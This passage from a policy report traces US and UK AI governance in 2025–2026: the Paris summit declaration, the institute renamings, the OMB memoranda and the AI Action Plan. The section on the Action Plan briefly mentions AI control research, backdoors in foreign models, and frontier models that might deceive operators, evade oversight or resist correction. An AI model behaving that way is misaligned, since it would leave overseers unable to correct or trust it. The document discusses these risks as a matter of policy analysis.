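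Supporters did not dwell on the qualification. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised a "full-throated rejection" of European-style precaution in favor of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to try new technologies without first seeking approval. French President Emmanuel Macron, by contrast, told the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward" and argued that people would reject AI if they could not trust it. But Macron also wanted to cut red tape, as did Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, who spoke directly after Vance, though he had already left. Laura Caroli, in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, observed that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's decision to play down risks and rights and emphasize investment.

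### The summit declaration and the two refusals

The summit ended with a declaration that neither the United States nor Britain signed. Its text was circulating before Vance spoke, as the Council of the European Union's copy, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), is dated February 7. The version published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists 58 countries as signatories, including China, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission.

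The declaration's priorities include wider access to AI, environmental sustainability and international cooperation on governance. Another is to make innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration", which was close to Vance's own complaint about massive players. The signatories also wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", among other things, and commended the summits at Bletchley Park and Seoul for advancing cooperation on AI safety, so Caroli went too far in writing that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official summit documents. Torchio (2025) made a more accurate criticism in *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre, which found no substantial commitments on safety in the declaration.

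The US government did not set out its reasons for refusing, according to the Law Gazette, and Vance did not mention the declaration in his speech. Reports of the American objections differ:

- CSIS reported that US officials disliked the emphasis on multilateral action and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment.
- Torchio wrote that the delegation objected to references to existential risk, to environmental impact and to a role for the United Nations.
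- The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned American concern about the words "sustainable and inclusive".

The environment appears in some form in all of these accounts, so it is the best-supported explanation. The published declaration does not contain the phrase "existential risk", so an objection to that phrase must have concerned an earlier draft or related discussions. PYMNTS reported that a source close to the organizers told reporters they had expected the United States to abstain.

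Britain did give reasons, and they were quite different. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said that ministers "agreed with much of" the declaration but thought it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". So Britain's complaint was that the declaration gave too little attention to one kind of risk. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Clark (2025) added that Britain had negotiated over the wording but failed to reach agreement on all of it. Another minister, Twycross (2025), repeated the original reasons in a letter that July. Britain also signed separate agreements at the summit, including ones on sustainability and cybersecurity.

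Some observers doubted the British government's explanation for not signing the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what in the text the government disagreed with. John Tasioulas, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, thought the reasons included "strategic alignment with the US" and Britain's existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's. Downing Street denied following Washington, and the prime minister's spokesperson claimed to be unaware of "the US reasons or position", according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. These denials are weak evidence either way, but the government kept to the same explanation for months.

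UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, cautiously welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the declaration as a sign of pragmatism and a chance to keep working closely with American partners. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact thought the refusal put the country's reputation for safe and ethical AI at risk. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, had urged all countries not to sign because it considered the declaration vague and unambitious. A country could therefore refuse to sign whether it wanted much more safety policy or less.

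### Britain's AI Security Institute

On February 14, three days after Vance's speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". But it also announces a new team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and a new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said that it had focused on security from the start.

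The announcement added that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* explained that the institute's staff were scientists and that deciding what counted as discrimination was not their job. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that other programs in the department dealt with bias, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI systems.

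The renamed institute's remit still included loss of control. Kyle said in Munich that its scientists wanted to know "how AI could undermine human control", and that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic". Vance had said nothing comparable. Kyle also called testing "not a blocker to innovation" and argued that businesses would adopt AI only if they could trust it. He saw the institute's work as helping the economy, whereas Vance had treated safety mainly as a distraction from building.

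The evidence that the renaming was a response to Vance is mostly its timing, though the assurance about free speech would have pleased Washington. The announcement also included a new police-related team, a defense partnership and an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, which officials are unlikely to have arranged in three days. Britain may still have had the new American administration in mind when it chose the name. The law firm Pinsent Masons, commenting on the refusal in Paris, suggested that Britain's position might reflect "rhetoric and signals" to markets and trade partners more than a major shift in policy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, by contrast, took the defense partnership as a sign that the government was turning toward military and security uses of frontier models. The institute regards such uses as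 a security risk in themselves because the models are vulnerable to cyberattack.

### From "Safety" to "Impact"

The AI summits had begun to change their emphasis before Vance arrived in Paris. The name no longer included the word "safety" after the first summit, and each host chose its own theme.

| Summit | Date | US position on the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | Signed |
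| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Signed |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | Did not sign |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | Signed |

The Seoul summit was still largely about safety. Ten countries and the European Union pledged there to establish safety institutes and a network to connect them, and AI companies signed voluntary safety commitments. France then widened the agenda to include investment, jobs, culture and the environment, and invited more than 1,000 participants, whereas Britain had capped attendance at 100. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), India opened its summit to the public, drew 300,000 people and devoted its program mainly to spreading the use of AI. Many governments outside the United States and Europe worried more about missing the benefits of AI than about its dangers.

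Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, led the US delegation to New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact" but doubted that it was "much more than cosmetic". He said too many international forums, such as the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, kept up a "general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought the world had left unused for decades, and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

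Kratsios also strengthened Vance's argument about incumbents. Vance had asked whose interests a safety rule served, and Kratsios asserted that policy focused on "safety and speculative risks" entrenches incumbents and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. Yet he opened the same speech by celebrating the size of America's largest AI and chip companies, and he had come to sell their products. Under the American AI Exports Program, Washington helps other countries buy American chips, data centers and models. Torres and Richards, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said approvingly that the American approach "benefits U.S. firms dominating applied AI markets". Kratsios responded to the worry about dependence by saying that partners would own what they bought and could build their own technology on it. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at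 India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes programs to include foreign companies in the export packages and to finance purchases by poorer countries.

Some of Kratsios's speech was closer to Macron's argument in Paris than to Vance's. He said the two main limits on the use of AI in the United States were lack of trust and uncertainty about regulation. Frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" were needed to earn that trust, he said, and he mentioned protections for children, workers and intellectual property. He also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The White House assigned it to NIST and CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, and said the standards should be secure and give the public confidence. A year earlier, the administration had kept the institute's staff away from the Paris summit.

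The United States signed the Delhi Declaration, along with China, the European Union and the rest of the G7. The text calls "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation of public trust, and refers to "voluntary" and "non-binding" frameworks. Brookings concluded that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

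## New wording at NIST and in the rules for federal agencies

Federal employees and the outside researchers who work with them get most of their instructions from documents less prominent than a vice president's speech, and the administration revised several of these between March and June 2025. NIST changed the research agreement for members of its AI Safety Institute consortium in March. In April, OMB, the White House budget office, replaced its rules on how agencies use and buy AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute in June. The new versions drop much of the Biden-era vocabulary but keep many of the procedures, although OMB removed several requirements that had protected individuals.

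### The consortium's research agreement

Organizations that join the consortium sign a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract that lets a federal laboratory and its outside partners share staff, facilities and data. In its original call for members, NIST invited "all organizations interested in AI safety" and said the agreement would support work on "safe and trustworthy AI".

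Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had issued new instructions. In a commentary that draws on Wired's report, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science*, Smith (2025) wrote that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. NIST also told scientists who work with the institute to prioritize "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness".

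The new wording comes from Executive Order 14179. The passage Smith quotes does not include the order's third goal, national security, although the administration later used that goal to justify the institute's testing.

The deleted terms covered different kinds of work. "AI safety" could mean tests for help with biological weapons, while "AI fairness" usually refers to differences in how well a system works for different groups of people. Smith regards bias in AI as a scientific matter, as the title of the commentary indicates. A researcher can measure whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with women than with men. Researchers can study political slant too, but they first have to decide what counts as a neutral answer, and neither the executive order nor the quoted instruction sets a standard.

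The change's effect on research is less clear. A list of expected skills does not forbid members to study anything, and Smith's account concerns the text of the agreement, not cancelled projects. But organizations could see from the list what their government partner wanted, and a university team that specialized in fairness had less reason to think its work would be welcome.

In 2026 NIST relaunched the consortium under a new name. FedScoop traced the change of name and scope to a recommendation in the Action Plan, the administration's AI strategy of July 2025. NIST said existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. It also said it was "restarting" the consortium's group on chemical and biological security, which implies that the group had stopped work even though the administration still wanted to study weapons risks. Bias remained a research subject, with one group on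 the bias and limitations of generative tools and another on risks and impacts.

### The memoranda of April 2025

OMB's rules apply much more broadly than the consortium agreement because they cover most of the federal government's own uses of AI, such as screening benefit claims or identifying criminal suspects. They exclude national security systems and regulate private companies only as suppliers. On April 3, 2025, OMB issued two memoranda to align the rules with Executive Order 14179. M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), replaced M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). M-25-22 dealt with purchasing.

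The administration's fact sheet, reproduced in the Benton Institute's *Fact Sheet*, said the memoranda "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration". In a statement from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI. This complaint has some independent support. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could struggle to navigate AI guidance added to the ordinary purchasing rules, particularly when deciding at what stage to assess risks.

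Civil rights groups had feared a much larger cut. In March 2025 a coalition led by the ACLU (2025) asked OMB to keep M-24-10's public inventories of agencies' AI uses and its minimum practices for uses that affect rights or safety. OMB kept the inventories and a shorter set of minimum practices.

Several passages of M-25-21 are edited versions of passages in M-24-10. The 2024 memorandum listed public goals that agencies could pursue with AI, beginning with more accessible government services and ending with economic competitiveness that benefits people throughout the country. The items in between covered hunger, climate change, public health, equity, democracy and human rights. In a similar list in the 2025 memorandum, OMB kept the first and last items almost word for word but replaced those in between with government efficiency and national security.

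OMB made smaller edits to the definition of risk. M-24-10 defined risks from AI as those related to "efficacy, safety, equity, fairness, transparency" and several other qualities. M-25-21 has the same list without "equity". M-24-10 also named outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" as a source of risk, while M-25-21 refers to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The older wording more clearly covers a system that never uses a person's race but still puts one racial group at a disadvantage, such as by relying on home addresses.

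The definition still included "safety" and "fairness", however, and OMB told agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". In the memorandum, OMB also promised "strong safeguards for civil rights, civil liberties, and privacy". Its main text does not mention ideological bias, which NIST had just asked its research partners to reduce.

### From two categories to "high-impact AI"

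M-24-10 had divided the AI uses that needed special care into two categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a principal basis for a decision that significantly affected a particular person's or organization's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if it could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. Agencies had to follow nine minimum practices for both categories and six more for rights-impacting AI.

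M-25-21 has one category, "high-impact AI", with seven practices. It covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights, access to services, health and safety, infrastructure or strategic assets. This includes most of what the old rules covered, but omits the environment and the explicit reference to voting infrastructure.

Both memoranda also list uses that agencies must presume fall into these categories. The 2025 list keeps many of the most contentious, including facial recognition by police, crime prediction, medical diagnosis, immigration risk assessments and decisions about public benefits. OMB left out election systems, industrial emissions, emotion detection, copying a person's voice without consent, and student monitoring. Some of these may still meet the general definition, but an agency must now decide that for itself. Both lists include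 blocking or hiding protected speech, so the Biden administration had already treated government censorship by AI as a threat to people's rights.

The presumption is also narrower. Under M-24-10 it applied when AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome on the list, while M-25-21 requires the AI to be a principal basis for the decision. An official who consults a risk score along with a dozen other documents could now more easily argue that it does not apply.

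### Which duties survived

The table compares the main practices. The 2024 practices in the last six rows applied only to rights-impacting AI, except for the duty to tell people that AI is in use.

| Practice | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Mandatory, in conditions close to real use | Mandatory, along with plans to reduce risks |
| Impact assessment | Mandatory | Mandatory, with a cost analysis added |
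| Independent review | A separate duty | Part of the impact assessment |
| Monitoring | Human review at least once a year | "Periodic" human review, where feasible |
| Training for operators | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Human oversight | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Human review and appeals | Mandatory where practicable | Mandatory "when appropriate" |
| Public feedback | Consult affected communities, including underserved ones | Let users and the public submit comments |
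| Tests for disparities between demographic groups | Mandatory | No separate duty |
| Telling people that AI is in use | Mandatory where it is likely to affect them | Not among the minimum practices |
| Telling people about an adverse decision | Mandatory | Not among the minimum practices |
| Opting out in favor of a human | Mandatory where practicable | Only in pilot programs, when possible |

The rules on waivers hardly changed. Each agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Both memoranda use that same wording. In both, the officer cannot delegate the decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and, with some exceptions, must publish a summary. An agency that neither follows the practices nor has a waiver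 must still stop using the system.

Merging the categories extended some protections. M-24-10 made appeals and public feedback minimum practices only for rights-impacting AI, whereas M-25-21 applies them to all high-impact AI.

The largest cut was to the requirements on discrimination. Under M-24-10, an agency first had to record whether its data included information such as race or age, and consider whether other data could stand in for it. The agency then had to test whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI for decisions.

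Under M-25-21 an agency still has to describe any data about protected groups, consider effects on civil rights and watch for violations of the law, but it no longer has to compare the system's accuracy across groups. Suppose a program that looks for benefit fraud wrongly flags elderly applicants twice as often as younger ones. An agency that checks only the overall error rate could miss this. Applicants would also find it harder to discover, because the agency no longer has to notify them when AI contributed to an adverse decision. They would still have a right to human review in many cases, but might not know they had a reason to ask for it.

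OMB also changed who decides that a risk is acceptable. M-24-10 barred agencies from using AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweighed its risks, and an independent reviewer had to check that they did. Under M-25-21, the reviewer identifies "concerns or gaps", and another official reads the comments and signs to accept the risk. OMB wanted agencies to give this authority to officials at the lowest appropriate level to speed up decisions. The signature makes one person accountable, which is an improvement if it makes that person careful, but the reviewer no longer has to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

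There are new ways around the practices as well:

- Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum sets no maximum for either.
- An official can decide that a use on the presumed list is not really high-impact by sending written documentation to the chief AI officer. Under M-24-10, only that officer could make the decision, on the basis of a risk assessment, and had to report it to OMB within 30 days. OMB now receives the decision only if it asks, although agencies still publish summaries.
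- Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document that they were following the practices. The deadline under M-24-10 had been December 1, 2024, so agencies that were already supposed to comply gained another year.

Brookings concluded that the new memoranda "signal continuity" in federal AI policy, and pointed out that Trump's first-term orders had already called for risk-based principles and inventories. OMB cites one of those orders, Executive Order 13960 on "trustworthy" AI, as a basis for the 2025 rules. The AI in Government Act of 2020 also required guidance of this kind, so OMB could not withdraw M-24-10 without replacing it. FAS also found elements similar to the Biden guidance, in a "more flexible, agency-driven model".

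Brookings's description of continuity is more accurate than the White House fact sheet on testing, oversight and waivers. It is less accurate on protections against discrimination, where OMB removed specific duties along with the word "equity". The effect of the flexible wording depends on the agency. A conscientious chief AI officer can run nearly the same program as before, while one under pressure to adopt AI quickly has more freedom to scale it back.

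### Rules for buying AI

The purchasing memorandum, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), replaced M-24-18. In it, OMB puts the aim of national leadership into practice by telling agencies to favor AI "developed and produced in the United States" as far as the law allows. Agencies must also guard against dependence on a single supplier, for example by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. Their contracts must permanently bar vendors from training commercial AI on nonpublic government data without the agency's explicit consent.

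M-25-22 extends the minimum practices to suppliers. A contract for a high-impact use must ensure compliance with M-25-21, and the agency must be able to test the product regularly, preferably with data the vendor has not seen. These requirements apply to contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, 180 days after the memorandum.

M-25-21 omits some earlier advice about generative AI. In M-24-10, OMB had encouraged agencies to demand the results of tests for "discriminatory, misleading, inflammatory, unsafe, or deceptive outputs", and to consider the carbon emissions of the models they bought. Both were recommendations, so removing them ended no legal duty. Agencies could still choose to check for such outputs under M-25-22, which gives them a general right to test products.

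### The AI Safety Institute before the renaming

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute, left in early February 2025, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025). Two weeks later, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including many in the offices that subsidize American chip manufacturing, and that the cuts would leave the safety institute "gutted".

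The dismissals in early March were much smaller. NIST let go 73 probationary employees (mostly recent hires with weaker job protection), 42 of whom worked in the chip offices. None were technical staff, sources told Axios (2025). The earlier figure, which still appears in accounts of the period, was for planned cuts.

At his confirmation hearing, Lutnick said that NIST, the institute's parent agency, "has some of the greatest scientists in the world" and praised its work on AI, as Fortune (2025) reported when the larger cuts seemed imminent. The decision he announced in June was consistent with that praise, since he kept the testing center, though with a new name and instructions.

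### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

On June 3, 2025, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's announcement, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), calls it "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards". He then promised that CAISI would ensure commercial systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

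Carvão (2025) called this language "somewhat contradictory" the next day. The first part also poorly describes the AI Safety Institute, which could not regulate or censor anyone, and the Biden order's reporting duty had ended more than four months earlier. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick, at a gala that evening, described CAISI as a place where people "voluntarily go to drive analysis and standards". That description also fit the institute he was replacing.

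Several of CAISI's six tasks continue the institute's work. The center is to develop guidelines with the rest of NIST, help industry write voluntary standards, make voluntary agreements with developers, and work with other agencies to evaluate models for dangerous capabilities. The department used the word "security" where the institute had used "safety". In August 2024, NIST announced agreements on "AI safety research, testing and evaluation", while CAISI is to arrange testing and research on "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems".

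The department narrowed the subject of the tests by telling CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". All three examples are forms of misuse. Discrimination and loss of control do not appear in the task list. The phrase "such as" leaves room for other risks, and an evaluator could argue that a model that evades its operators threatens national security. But the word "demonstrable" could be used to justify putting off work on dangers that nobody has yet observed.

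CAISI was also to compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the use of foreign AI, and search adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden features that let someone control or misuse a system). It was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards". This is a considerable change for a measurement laboratory. The institute had collaborated with AI safety bodies around the world, whereas CAISI also had to argue for American companies' interests. Foreign governments may reasonably wonder whether a standard it proposes is the best technical choice or the one that suits American firms, even if the scientists who wrote it considered only technical merit.

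Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) saw the new name as a sign of "a deeper change in national priorities". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in a statement published by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group wanted the testing to continue, so it had reason to emphasize anything that supported that goal. Each reading fits part of the task list, which kept the tests for weapons and cyberattacks but added the foreign assignments as a new priority.

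### Money and company agreements

CAISI's regular budget did not change with its name. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. That was also the most NIST could legally spend on the institute in a year, according to a May 2025 letter to Congress published by Public Knowledge (2025). Its signatories warned that a cut of more than 10 percent to NIST's overall budget in 2024, which Congress extended through 2025, was already making the work harder.

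The center received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. Spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, the loan raised the center's budget to about $15 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, notes that the loan predates the renaming and was meant for a narrower purpose that included testing models for dual-use capabilities. The loan is therefore not evidence that the administration expanded the center in June 2025.

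The administration asked Congress to cut NIST's overall budget by $325 million in fiscal 2026. MeriTalk reported that a House subcommittee rejected the request and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million. The administration's stated objection was to awards for curricula that it said promoted "a radical climate agenda", which had little to do with AI testing. But CAISI relies on NIST's other laboratories for part of its work, so a cut that large could have weakened it too.

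The testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also outlasted the institute that had signed them. In May 2026 a spokesperson described them as "ongoing" under updated memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had renegotiated them to reflect Lutnick's directions and the Action Plan, and announced the changes along with new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk quoted CAISI's new director, Chris Fall, on the need for "independent, rigorous measurement science" to understand frontier AI and what it means for national security.

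## The AI Action Plan of July 2025

Executive Order 14179 made "global AI dominance" the national goal and told officials to write a plan for achieving it. The White House published the plan, *America's AI Action Plan*, on July 23, 2025. It has no section on AI safety, but its programs on defense research, weapons, biosecurity and cybersecurity include much of the work that the Biden administration had grouped under that name. The plan omits the work on discrimination, which the Biden administration had also treated as part of AI safety.

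### Public comments and company requests

On February 6, 2025, the National Science Foundation issued the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). It asked the public for policies that would sustain American dominance and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. Responses were limited to 15 pages and due by March 15. The suggested topics included "technical and safety standards" and "risks, regulation and governance", so officials were still willing to hear about safety by that name. Civil rights and discrimination were not on the list, though respondents could raise any AI policy topic.

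The government received 10,068 submissions, which the Institute for Progress (IFP) sorted with the help of AI. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), individuals sent about 93 percent of them. Most of these were short and negative, and about 95 percent concerned copyright. From the longer submissions, mainly from organizations, IFP extracted 4,784 recommendations, including 1,129 on infrastructure and 605 on evidence of AI's risks. Developers of frontier models concentrated on infrastructure, deregulation and global engagement, and avoided ethics, civil rights and evidence of risks.

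OpenAI's letter largely fits that description. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, asked for relief from the 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced so far that year. In return, companies would share information with the federal government and give it access to their systems on a "purely voluntary" basis. The Commerce Department would oversee the arrangement, "perhaps by reimagining the US AI Safety Institute". Its staff would develop standards for protecting frontier models from national security risks, compare American systems with those of rivals, and look for backdoors in foreign models. Lehane also asked the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted material, and argued that the proposals together would help the country stay ahead of China.

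Anthropic was a partial exception, since most of the first half of its letter concerns dangerous capabilities. Anthropic (2025) asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute and expand its testing. The company reported that its own model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had improved at some parts of biological weapons development, and that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model anyone could download, answered most questions about such weapons even when the questioner's intent was clearly malicious. Anthropic thought the government should require developers to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks, but that officials first needed the capacity to gather that evidence. It also asked for tighter controls on chip exports, better security at AI companies and 50 gigawatts of new power for the industry by 2027. The letter opens with support for American "dominance and leadership", and in it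 Anthropic presented the testing as a matter of national security.

Both companies had therefore adopted much of the administration's vocabulary months before the plan appeared. OpenAI's proposals for the institute also resemble the tasks in the plan and those that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the institute's successor, CAISI, in June. This does not prove that the administration took them from OpenAI, since Anthropic had also asked for tests of foreign models, and the idea would have appealed to any official worried about China.

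Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* names Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, as the plan's main staff drafter. Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, by then national security adviser, signed its introduction.

### The three pillars and their legal weight

The plan has 28 pages and three "pillars". The first, on innovation, covers deregulation, research, worker training, and the use of AI by businesses and government. The second is about building data centers, chip factories and power supplies. The third, on diplomacy and security, aims to sell American AI to allies, keep advanced chips from adversaries, and test frontier models for security risks. For each topic, the plan gives a short rationale and then recommends actions, many of them with a named lead agency. The Wilson Center, a research institution in Washington, counted 103 recommendations.

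The plan opens with a quotation from Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". According to the introduction, whichever country has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. This comes closer to explaining "dominance" than the January order did. It suggests a rough measure, the size of a country's whole AI industry, including its infrastructure and customers, and helps explain why so much of the plan is about construction and exports. The word "safety" occurs only once in the plan, in "safety-critical".

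The administration also slightly changed its case against the Biden order. In the February request, officials claimed that the order had "hampered" companies by imposing burdensome requirements. In the plan, they wrote that it "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", although the introduction still refers to Biden's "dangerous actions". The later claim is easier to defend because it concerns where the rules were heading rather than harm they had already done.

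The plan also justifies regulatory restraint by calling AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Yet it attributes the slow adoption of AI in fields such as health care partly to distrust and to "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". Biden administration officials had similarly argued that safety work would help innovation. The Trump White House drew a different conclusion and recommended voluntary national standards and "regulatory sandboxes", where companies can try out AI tools with regulators' support.

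The plan has no force of law. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, describes it as an advisory document with no direct authority over federal agencies. An agency chosen to lead on a recommendation knows what the White House wants but gains no new power or money, and the plan contains no budget figures. Officials need executive orders, existing statutes, contracts or new legislation to carry it out. Trump signed three executive orders, which do bind agencies, on the day the plan was published.

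### Where each safety concern went

In the introduction, the White House promises to prevent the misuse and theft of advanced technology and to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". The table shows where the main concerns of the Biden period appear in the plan.

| Earlier concern | Wording in the plan | Who leads | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control; models nobody fully understands | "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness" | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Unpredictable systems are hard to use in defense and wherever lives are at stake |
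| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | "national security risks" | CAISI, with other expert agencies | American models show what adversaries will soon have |
| Biological misuse | "nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification" | No agency named for screening; OSTP for data sharing | AI could give malicious actors new ways to make pathogens |
| Accidents | "AI Incident Response" | NIST, including CAISI, for standards | System failures could disrupt critical services |
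| Unfair treatment | "free from top-down ideological bias" | No agency named for purchasing; NIST for its risk framework | AI will shape education, work and media |

The White House recommended a DARPA program on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its outputs), control (methods for keeping a system within set limits even if it does not behave as intended), and adversarial robustness (the ability to withstand inputs designed to make a system fail). It also recommended prioritizing all three in the next national research strategy and holding a "hackathon" in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses. It acknowledged that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".

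The Biden order had mentioned loss of control only briefly. The plan made it more prominent as a research topic but less prominent as a danger to test for. Its list of dangers for frontier model evaluations does not include a model that deceives its operators or evades their oversight. The plan mentions "backdoors and other malicious behavior" only in AI systems from adversary countries.

The military rationale need not make the research less useful, since a method for tracing a model's errors could work as well in a hospital as in a command center. But that rationale could influence which problems receive funding. Commanders want a system that behaves predictably under attack, while people worried about catastrophe also want assurance that a highly capable system will accept correction when it is pursuing the wrong goal. The plan does not discuss this second concern.

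Work on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks changed least. The plan lists nearly the same dangers as the Biden order, adding explosives to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. CAISI was to build the tests with national security agencies and research institutions, and the government was to recruit leading AI researchers to keep the tests up to date. But Biden had required developers to report their own test results, while the plan recommends evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers", which a company can decline.

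The White House justified the tests mainly as a way to learn about foreign threats. This is a good reason to test American models early, and it could persuade officials who had no interest in "AI safety". It applies less to a criminal in the United States who uses an American model, though the same tests would help there too. CAISI was also to examine adversaries' models for security flaws and foreign influence, and to assess how widely Americans were using those models.

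The plan is stricter than existing policy on biological misuse. To make a pathogen from a digital sequence, someone usually has to order synthetic DNA or buy a machine that makes it, so suppliers can check both the sequence and the customer. A 2024 federal framework already required recipients of federal life-science funding to use suppliers that attest to screening orders. The plan would extend this requirement to all institutions with federal research funding and enforce it "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also asks OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, so that a customer rejected by one company could not simply go to another.

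Screening works regardless of which AI model, if any, the would-be attacker used. But it puts the burden on laboratories and DNA suppliers, and none on the developer of a model that offers dangerous advice.

The plan treated AI system failures as a cybersecurity problem. NIST and CAISI were to work with industry to include AI in the standards and tools of incident response teams, the specialists who contain a breach or restore a failed system. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to revise its instructions for federal agencies to have security officers consult AI and privacy officials. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead a new center through which operators of power grids, water systems and other infrastructure would share information about AI threats.

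These measures are better suited to a sudden failure that many people notice than to a diagnostic tool that keeps running but repeatedly misses the same disease. The Biden order had directed the health department to track clinical errors caused by AI, and the plan has no similar requirement. It does recommend that AI in "safety-critical" uses be able to detect changes in its own performance, which might catch some such errors.

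The plan does not use the words "discrimination" or "fairness". Its section on free speech and American values recommends that the government buy frontier language models only from developers who ensure that their systems are objective. The plan also calls for CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers, and for NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide.

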